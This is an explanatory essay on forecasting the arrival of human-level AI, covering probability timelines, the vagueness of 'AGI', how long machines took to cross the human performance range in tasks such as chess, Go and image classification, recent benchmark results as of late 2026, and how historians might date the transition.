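# When Human-Level AI Will Arrive: Why the Forecast Is a Range of Dates

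## What a forecast of human-level AI says

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all intellectual work. The term is loosely defined, and so are its alternatives. Many researchers and companies use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI with broad ability comparable to a person's, but they differ on how much ability that requires. The idea is older than either term. In 1950 Alan Turing asked whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation, and people have been predicting when some version of that will happen for most of the time since.

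A forecaster's *timeline* is a set of probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. That level or effect is called the *threshold*. The question of when human-level AI will arrive has three parts: which level the forecaster has in mind, what event counts as arrival, and how sure the forecaster is. Two people who agree about everything that will happen can still give dates decades apart if they have different levels in mind or count different events as arrival.

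### The level and the event

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a stricter definition, AI that at least equals the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The threshold in the main surveys of AI researchers is machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People differ so much in ability that a machine might surpass ordinary workers years before it surpasses experts.

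Breadth and skill are also separate measures of an AI. George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A forecaster who cares mostly about breadth will give an earlier date than one who requires mastery in every area.

The date also depends on which event is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages of arrival. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into products and ordinary work. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist and economists mostly forecast the transformation,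 so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

The gap between the stages can be long. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity rose across whole sectors only two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), but nobody knows how much of that lag will carry over to AI. Some forecasters avoid the problem by defining the threshold by AI's effects, using the term *transformative AI*. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord that Forethought published in early 2026, uses the term for AI that could, for example, double the global rate of technological progress.

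Even if forecasters agreed on the level and the event, they would still disagree about the date. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Probabilities are the way to express these remaining differences in belief about the future.

### How to read a timeline

Here is an invented timeline, dated December 2026, for one threshold whose wording doesn't matter yet. The second column gives *cumulative probabilities*, meaning the chance that human-level AI has arrived by the end of each year. The probability can't fall from one row to the next, because anything that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2031.

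| By the end of | Chance that it has arrived | Added since the row above | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2028 | 25% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 2029 | 37% | 12 points | 12 points |
| 2030 | 45% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 2031 | 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2035 | 65% | 15 points | just under 4 points |
| 2040 | 75% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 2060 | 90% | 15 points | under 1 point |
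| 2100 | 94% | 4 points | 0.1 points |
| Any date at all | 96% | 2 points | – |

The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, here the end of 2031. The 10% date is the end of 2027 and the 90% date is the end of 2060. The 33 years between them are the *80% interval*. The remaining 20% is split equally between arrival before the end of 2027 and no arrival by the end of 2060. The last row gives the chance of "never", which is 100% less 96%, or 4%.

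The most likely single year is 2028, with 15 points in the last column. The row for 2035 also adds 15 points, but spreads them over four years. The most likely year is three years before the median date, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is only 25%. The two dates differ because the distribution is lopsided. Arrival cannot happen earlier than now, so the early probability is concentrated in a few years, while the late probability thins out over many decades, with no latest possible date.

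The table doesn't give an average date because an average would have to include the 4% of cases in which human-level AI never arrives, and "never" has no numerical value. This is one practical reason forecasters quote medians.

A median also moves later as time passes without human-level AI. Suppose that 2027 and 2028 pass without it and the forecaster learns nothing else. The 25 percentage points she gave those two years are gone, and the remaining 75 must now count as the whole. Half of 75 is 37.5, so the new median is the date at which the old column reaches 62.5% (25 + 37.5), which is around the spring of 2035 if the probability is spread evenly between the rows. The median has moved more than three years later in two years, though the forecaster has not changed her mind about how AI develops.

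Real timelines have this shape. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Forethought reproduces his distribution from early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this as "four years" because nearly everyone would hear "between three and five years" and miss both the 10% chance Kokotajlo put on the first year and the 10% he put beyond the twenty-fifth.

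Newspapers have already confused the most likely year with the median. In January 2026 the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that reporters had compared the group's old most likely year with the output of a new model run on the median settings of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland. The reporters were right about the direction, though. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The group has since published newer forecasts.

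The percentages in any such table depend on three factors. Hardware limits how much calculation, or *compute*, developers can use to train and run an AI system. Techniques determine how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute, and present techniques may be unable to reach the threshold. Effort determines how fast hardware and techniques improve. It consists of money, researchers and the research that AI systems now do.

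### Uncertainty and vagueness

Even a forecaster who knew every future fact, including every chip, budget, test score and lost job, might be unable to narrow her forecast to a single date because of how the question is worded.

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear using the clarity test, which Howard (1988) set out in *Decision Analysis*. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and instrument but has no judgement of her own. A question is clear if she can answer it without asking what it means. She could answer "Will an AI system score above 90% on this exam before 2028?" as long as the exam and the scoring rules are fixed. She could not answer "Will human-level AI exist before 2028?", even knowing exactly what every AI system will be able to do by then, without asking which tasks count, how well the machine must do them, and whether a few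 persistent failures matter.

The range of dates comes partly from uncertainty about the future, which evidence can reduce, and partly from the vagueness of "human-level AI", which no evidence about the world will remove. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) makes the same distinction in ecology. It separates epistemic uncertainty, which concerns determinate facts, from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the language, and notes that most earlier classifications in ecology dealt only with the epistemic kind.

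Philosophers count a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates cases that look borderline only because we lack the right instrument from absolute ones, which no possible inquiry could settle because the question itself is incomplete. Twilight, for example, is borderline between day and night, and there is no exact moment when twilight begins either. Similarly, people may disagree about when machines reached the human level and also about when it first became reasonable to disagree.

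When a term has several senses, a forecaster can remove the ambiguity by saying which one she means, for example by naming OpenAI's definition. That doesn't remove vagueness, because a single definition can still have borderline cases. OpenAI's refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves unclear how much work counts as "most" and which work is included.

She can go further and stipulate an exact test. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus do this because they eventually have to declare each forecast right or wrong. But an exact test replaces the vague concept with a new one, which people should judge by how simple and useful it is and how much of the old usage it keeps. Sarma and colleagues add that concrete criteria make the target narrower and so easier to hit, and that prediction markets therefore probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. The logic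 seems right to me, and it means that a market's early date is weak evidence about the broader target.

A forecast of "60% by 2030" can be ambiguous if "human-level AI" is only vaguely defined. One forecaster might mean that there is a 60% chance of a system that everyone would call human-level. Another might be certain what the systems of 2030 will be like and expect 60% of people to call them human-level. A government would prepare quite differently for these two forecasts.

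The concept of AGI is still useful. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to rope themselves together for the stretch inside the cloud. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually, and no single step takes them from outside to inside. The cloud's edge was always blurred, but from the valley the blur was small compared with the distance left to walk. Similarly, if people disagree for six years about whether AGI has arrived, that hardly affects a forecast of arrival in fifty years, but it is twice as long as the whole wait in a forecast of three years.

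### Where AI stands in December 2026

It is already hard to say whether AI has reached human level. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts it among hundreds of long-standing problems that AI has solved since September. AI agents also use software tools to carry out multistep tasks, making decisions as they go. Their ability is uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores for GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September, of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

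Well-informed people disagree about whether current AI systems have already reached human level. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said after Astra's release that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it, as the AGI Society notes, and researchers have no generally accepted test.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had already argued in February, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that the models of that time had human-level intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they sorted the evidence into tiers of adequate conversation, expert problem-solving and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and held that leading models had met the first two. They did not require the top tier, since few humans would meet it.

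Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is still in the future. In October he gave 2028 or 2029 as the date, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Earlier in the year, he said AI still needed to learn continuously from experience, remember better and reason consistently. He disagrees with Chen and colleagues partly about the standard for AGI, because they would not require a machine to have a perfection that no individual person has. The disagreement also involves a forecast of how long developers will need to add the missing abilities.

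Mathematical ability alone cannot show that an AI has reached human level. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such a model would be better than the best human at one task and worse than an ordinary adult at another, so the date at which it counted as human-level would depend on which tasks the forecaster included.

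## How long machines take to cross the range of human ability

An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but struggled to plan a wedding would have no single place on a scale of human ability. Forecasters can still ask how long machines take to go from weak to strong human performance at one task, and how those periods line up across many tasks. Whether a forecaster means matching ordinary workers or top experts hardly matters if machines cross that range in weeks, but it can move the forecast by decades if the crossing takes that long.

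### Hall's phases of AI

*Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of J. Storrs Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI*, names the stages of AI with Greek prepositions. Hypohuman AI (*hypo*, below) is less capable than people. Diahuman AI (*dia*, through) is crossing the range of human intelligence. Epihuman AI (*epi*, upon or after) is just above the ablest individuals. Hall pictured it as the ten smartest people you know, without their egos, copied a hundred times and working on one project. A hyperhuman AI (*hyper*, over) would resemble a thousand tightly joined epihuman AIs and could produce as much as the whole human race.

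Hall's other two terms describe kinds of mind and can apply at any level of ability. Designers would build parahuman AI (*para*, alongside) around theories of how humans think, so that it could work closely with people, as a teacher or secretary does. Allohuman AI (*allo*, other) would have senses or motives different from ours. Hall's examples are Mr. Spock and an intelligent ant.

He used "diahuman" for a phase of development, and only by extension for an individual AI in that phase. He rejected the more obvious term, "human-equivalent", as misleading. Programs in 2007 played chess beyond the human range but were still below it in reading and writing, so no program was equivalent to a person. The phase also has no exact start or end, because the limits of human ability are fuzzy and it is hard to say which abilities to compare.

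Hall nevertheless claimed that "AI is entering the early stages of the diahuman phase right now", because some people, like the AI systems of the time, learn poorly and can competently do only simple jobs, with training. The core of the phase would come when AI could learn by itself, and the final part when it could also decide what it needed to learn. By that standard, AI in December 2026 is well into the phase but may not have completed its core, since Hassabis said earlier this year that AI still lacked continuous learning, among other abilities.

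Hall expected diahuman AI to have little effect on the human condition because he assumed that AI would soon move beyond that phase. But he thought the economic effects could be significant if the phase lasted long enough for falling hardware costs to make human-equivalent robots much cheaper than human labour.

### Crossing times, task by task

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about AI progress, has estimated how long machines take to cross the range of human ability in several tasks. Each estimate requires the date a machine first matched a human beginner and the date one first surpassed the best human. The available evidence is often insufficient to establish one or both dates.

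| Task | Start marker | End marker | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at about beginner strength | 2006: a program's rating passes the highest human rating | About 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion, who then withdraws | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987: programs outplay beginners | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
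| StarCraft | 1998: simple programs can beat new players | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | About 21 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | 1996: an algorithm performs just below expert level | 2016: an algorithm performs as well as eight specialists | 10 as published, 20 by the markers |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 2012: a program beats the typical untrained person | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 |

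Chess has the best data because players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. Ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. The roboticist Hans Moravec placed a 1957 program at about 800, apparently without giving a source. This was probably also the first program to play complete games, so machines may have spent no time below the human range. In 2006, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902, and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

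The more famous date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion. Using that as the end marker would shorten the crossing to 40 years. AI Impacts prefers the ratings because a player can win one match without being the stronger player overall. The start marker could also be earlier. A chart by L. Stephen Coles puts a machine above 1000 points in about 1950, which would make the crossing at least 56 years. The choice of markers can therefore change the chess figure by 16 years.

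The figure for Go is a minimum because programs may have outplayed beginners before 1987, the earliest date Grace (2020) could establish in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The date is uncertain because early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings. She ends the period in May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. A short match is weak evidence of who is stronger, so she also considers a newer version, which by October could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the newer version would win more than half.

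The same history of computer Go can also look like a sudden jump. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalls his earlier account, in which no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, but one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Those six months cover only the progress from professional to champion, whereas Grace's thirty years cover the whole range of human ability.

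AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates a crossing time of 38 years but describes its data as somewhat unreliable. Counting from 1961, when programs were more clearly past beginner level, gives 33 years. The end date is also doubtful, since the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of pancreatic cancer and the program, Chinook, never beat him.

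The markers for StarCraft, a real-time war game, are weaker still. Korzekwa (2020) based the start on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end marker is DeepMind's AlphaStar beating a professional who seems to have ranked about 13th in that year's championship circuit, which did not show that it could beat the best human. The two markers also come from different games, the original StarCraft and StarCraft II. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa mostly agreed with critics that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Anyone who thinks a fair contest requires human speed would put the end of the crossing later.

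Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the back of the eye. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* begins with a 1996 algorithm that caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. The average ophthalmologist in her sources caught 82% and cleared 95%. Google's 2016 algorithm caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson puts the crossing at about ten years, although the two algorithms are twenty years apart. Both performed close to expert level, so either figure covers only the top of the human range. Good results in a study may not carry over to clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most performed no better than human graders.

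ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. The three-year figure in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) is based on tests of very few people. Five people, made up of the researchers and some friends, scored a median of 81%. The standard for trained people comes from the better of two people who had practised the categories. That person got 5.1% wrong, while the 2015 program got 4.5% wrong. People don't compete at ImageNet, so nobody knows how well a talented and highly practised person could do.

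### Whether the human range is narrow

Crossings that last decades conflict with an influential argument that machines will cross the human range almost at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, explains its basis in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. People usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky adds a mouse and a chimpanzee and extends the line far beyond Einstein, so that the two humans are almost side by side. He reasons that the two humans' brains have the same parts and differ only by small genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more in design. Nick Bostrom uses a similar line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

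To give a forecast, the argument must also assume that a small difference in brain design means a small difference in engineering effort, and that a small effort takes little time. In Alexander's illustration of where this leads, AI might reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day.

Katja Grace, who leads much of AI Impacts' work on this question, replied in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that machines had improved gradually through the human range for about four decades in chess and about two in backgammon. She accepted that board games could be exceptions, but machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be progressing gradually through the range. Combining many such skills, each improving at its own pace, probably wouldn't make the overall crossing much faster.

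AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests that harmful mutations could explain why people with such similar brains perform so differently. These mutations appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people will differ in ability however hard it is to improve a brain. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest can run a mile in a quarter of the time a mediocre runner needs.

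This explanation weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because similar brains would no longer imply a small engineering effort. It also limits what his critics can claim, because if large differences between people would exist whatever the truth about intelligence, they are weak evidence of how fast AI will improve. The measured crossing times are better evidence, though they come from narrow systems.

Grace gives a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. By her figures, chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. She estimates the equivalent gain from doubling brain size. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size has a correlation of roughly one third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations of size correspond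 to about two of intelligence, which one author's estimate suggests is worth about 300 Elo points. An AI that improved with hardware in the same way would gain five to ten times as much from each doubling as a chess program does. As Grace says, every step in the calculation is shaky, but it shows how a slow crossing in chess could be compatible with a fast one in general ability.

Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like the village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He adds that the interval is still a small part of AI's 75-year history. The extreme version, that the crossing takes a day, does not fit what has happened with language models.

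### Training and the lack of a single scale

A reader who commented on Grace's article objected that chess ratings mix general intelligence with years of practice. If a language model trained on general text were given extra training on British history, its history answers might improve by as much as AI in general had improved over twenty years, but this would not show how widely general intelligence varies. People may also choose games like chess for competition because practice helps so much. General intelligence could therefore have a narrow range even though machines took 49 years to cross the human range in chess.

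The objection is a good reason not to use chess to measure the range of general intelligence. It matters less for most forecasts of human-level AI, because their thresholds refer to useful work. Employers hire trained people, so a machine has to match a trained person's performance, however much of it comes from practice. Training also can't be the whole reason some crossings are slow, because the two human standards for ImageNet differ mainly in how much the person had practiced, and machines crossed that gap in three years.

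Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objects to measuring intelligence on a single scale. He argues that no one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that no single AI will do everything better than people do. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

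Kelly is right that there is no single scale, but his conclusion goes too far. A machine that beats every person at every task on a list comes out ahead however one weights the tasks, so the comparison doesn't need a common scale. His argument does mean that each ability has its own crossing time. Kelly also expected a general-purpose mind to do many things but none of them very well. Claude, a general-purpose model, has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which counts against that prediction.

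### Crossings since 2020

Recent models have moved quickly from below expert level to above it. When researchers created GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with PhDs scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. In December 2024, a model scored 87.7%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it within one or two years. They discount many of the reported results because companies often grade their own models and some models have memorised parts of the tests.

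Competition mathematics provides some of the firmest evidence because the problems are new each year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, another DeepMind system worked from the ordinary wording within the students' time limit and scored 35 points, an officially certified gold-medal standard. These results don't show how long machines take to cross the full range of human ability, because a silver medallist is already far above a beginner.

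For programming, the recent evidence is mostly about the top of the range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reported that the best AI systems could beat all but the very best programmers on competitive coding questions and resolve more than 70% of a set of real software issues. These results don't give a crossing time without a date for when models first matched a novice. Whether AI has passed the top of the range also depends on the length of the task. Margondai and colleagues cite RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, on which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours, but half as high when each had 32 hours. AI could be above the human range on short tasks and inside it on long ones, which is why some researchers now measure AI by the length of task it can complete.

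Research mathematics may be the fastest case. Around the end of 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with no human input, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even this weaker result proved in his lifetime. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came six weeks later.

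AI went from a first open problem to the most famous one in the field in less than a year, but both markers are debatable. Solving any open problem is a trained researcher's work, so the starting point is well above beginner level. At the other end, Alpöge worked alongside the model, so the proof doesn't show what the model could have done alone. A human may also have matched the result. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and had shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it.

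A fairer comparison with chess would start lower in the human range. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses scores on technical and scientific benchmarks to put AI models and groups of people on one scale. Its dates come from a straight line fitted to the best models' scores over time.

| Human group | Score on the scale | Date the AI trend crosses it |
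|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled person from another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

Crossing the range of human ability would take just under five years. Chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1300, a little below the average player, to 2800. On the Policy Lab's scale, the gap between an expert and a top performer is as large as that between an average person and an expert. This fits AI Impacts' view that the human range is wide, and suggests that the crossing would be fast because AI is improving fast.

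The scale is rough. Most human groups have only two to four scores each, and the Policy Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, average people ranked above experts. The projected date also looks late for mathematics, because the human teams in the data collectively solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours, and GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of that benchmark's hardest tier.

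*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found a similar pace using different methods. It rated thousands of test questions by the kinds and levels of ability they require. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, language models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 on every ability the study could compare. Since 2024 or 2025, they have had enough knowledge to answer most questions that call for graduate-level knowledge. A student takes about ten years to make the same progress. All the questions were in text, and the models could not use outside tools.

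Crossings have become shorter, at least for tasks with answers that are easy to check. The one- or two-year figures exaggerate the change because they cover only the climb to expert level, not the full range from beginner, and Go programs also covered the last part of their range in months. New benchmarks also make progress look faster. Their designers make them hard for current models, so models are often near the top of the human range by the time they start to score well. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that tests meant to remain challenging for years now become too easy within months. But the Policy Lab's estimate starts with the average person and is still about five years, compared with decades for chess.

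The same may not hold for other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures clearly sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem before answering. It cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

### Four abilities that cross at different times

The Policy Lab has since replaced its single scale with four. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) treats models and groups of people as test-takers and estimates each one's separate abilities from its pattern of scores. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were about level with skilled people from outside the field on long tasks that an AI must do by itself. They had probably passed the average person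 on abstract puzzles but were still behind experts. The fourth scale covers older question-and-answer tests that nobody has run on the newest models.

These estimates are based on little data, since the typical candidate has about six scores. Four of the ten runs of the analysis reached a different solution, in which average people were still ahead on abstract puzzles. The result for science reflects breadth of knowledge more than the ability to do research, since even specialists with PhDs scored only 43% on one of the chemistry tests.

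Ability can be just as uneven within one task. Alexander suggests that a machine may seem to spend years in the human range because it is far better than people at some parts of the task and far worse at others. When he was writing, self-driving cars had faster reflexes than any human driver but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. After Deep Blue's victory, people could still play some parts of chess better than computers, and a person and a computer together could beat either alone. He doubts this is the full explanation, because it would be a coincidence for the strengths and weaknesses to average out within the human range so often.

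To see how uneven ability affects a forecast, suppose a forecaster defines human-level AI by just four abilities. The dates for chess, Go and photographs are AI Impacts' estimates. The dates for abstract puzzles come from the four-scale index, so a machine enters the human range on puzzles when it passes the average person.

| Ability | Enters the human range | Leaves the human range |
|---|---|---|
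| Chess | 1957 | 2006 |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 |
| Classifying photographs | 2012 | 2015 |
| Abstract puzzles | By August 2026 | Mid-2028 (projected) |

Machines first reached human level at one of the four abilities in 1957. They were at least human-level at all four by August 2026, when the last ability entered the human range. If the projection is right, they will be above all humans at all four in mid-2028, and the whole passage, from the earliest entry to the latest exit, will have taken 71 years, although the longest single crossing took 49. Faster crossings shorten the time between one ability's entry and its exit, but a forecaster can't infer from them when the last ability will enter.

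Machines have never been within the human range at all four abilities at once. They surpassed the best human chess players six years before they entered the human range at classifying photographs. In 1990, a computer running the best available programs would have been within the human range at chess and Go but worse than untrained people at photographs and puzzles. In 2020, it would have been better than the best human players at both games but worse than the average person at puzzles. Neither computer would have been equivalent to a person, which was Hall's reason for rejecting the term.

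The end date depends heavily on which tasks are on the list. Machines would have finished in 2017 if the list left out abstract puzzles, but including them makes the date a projection with a wide margin of error, reaching as late as 2035 at 95% confidence. If the forecaster adds household chores, there is no good estimate, because robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to 2026 figures that Margondai and colleagues cite.

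Most definitions of human-level AI leave out physical work, but machines are also far behind people in some mental abilities, such as learning from little experience. Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13, whereas developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. If a definition requires an AI to match people in this ability, machines could surpass every expert in many fields and still not meet it.

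## How historians might date the transition

Machines reached human level at chess decades before they reached it at abstract puzzles, so a record of separate abilities gives no single date for human-level AI. Historians face this problem with most large changes and usually choose a date anyway. They have several ways of doing so, which for AI give dates years or decades apart.

Even a historian with a complete record of the transition would need to know what happened afterwards to date it. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who records every event the instant it happens. The chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew then how long the fighting would last. People living through the arrival of human-level AI may be similarly unable to date it.

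### The first working example

Historians of technology often date a change by the earliest machine that worked. This method is less exact than it sounds, because the date depends heavily on how the machine is described, as the history of computing shows.

| Machine | Working by | What it was first at |
|---|---|---|
| Z3, Berlin | 1941 | Running programs automatically, using telephone relays |
| Atanasoff–Berry Computer, Iowa | 1942 | Calculating electronically, but only to solve sets of linear equations |
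| Colossus, Bletchley Park | 1944 | Electronic codebreaking that operators could reprogram within limits |
| ENIAC, Philadelphia | 1945 | General-purpose electronic calculation |
| Manchester "Baby" | 1948 | Running a program held in the same electronic memory as its data |

ENIAC is usually called the first general-purpose electronic computer, but each of the others was first under a slightly different description. Michael Williams, a historian of computing, remarked in *The First Computers* (2000) that anyone who adds enough adjectives can claim that a favourite machine was first. For these machines, the choice of description changes the date by seven years. New facts can also change the ranking. The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so for three decades historians ranked the machines without knowing about it. An AI company could likewise have the first AGI for some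 time before outsiders knew.

The method works better for the aeroplane. Most historians accept 17 December 1903, when Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds in North Carolina, although many Brazilians prefer Alberto Santos-Dumont's public flights in Paris in 1906. Few people believed the Wright brothers at the time. In 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* wrote that they were either fliers or liars, and most of the doubt lasted until Wilbur Wright flew before crowds near Le Mans in August 1908. The Smithsonian Institution, whose former head Samuel Langley had built a rival machine, did not withdraw its claims for Langley's aeroplane until 1942. Years of expert doubt are therefore weak evidence that a claimed first is false, and no evidence that it is true, since people also doubted many inventors whose machines never flew.

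Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University applied this method to AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that the leading chatbots of that time could competently handle new tasks they hadn't been trained for, which earlier AI systems had never managed. They predicted that people would recognise those chatbots decades later as the first true examples of AGI, just as people now recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They thought commentators resisted this conclusion partly because they distrusted the tests, and partly because they were attached to rival theories of AI or to the idea that humans are special.

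Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he told Musser that AGI came with language. A model that predicts text well has to learn a lot about the world, and users can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another longtime AGI researcher, replied that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

The comparison with ENIAC depends on how AI develops from here. Historians honour ENIAC because later computers did the same kind of work faster and more cheaply. If chatbots develop into systems that everyone accepts as AGI, the models of 2022 and 2023 will look like the start of the transition. If AGI comes from some other technique, those models may look more like Langley's aeroplane, a serious attempt outside the main line of development.

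Others have chosen later models. According to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*, the investor Marc Andreessen put the moment in the first half of 2026 and credited GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 jointly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose his company's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. He said that in a couple of years, people asking when AGI was created would settle on "about this time", and perhaps on this model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a historical claim, not a report that Astra had passed a test.

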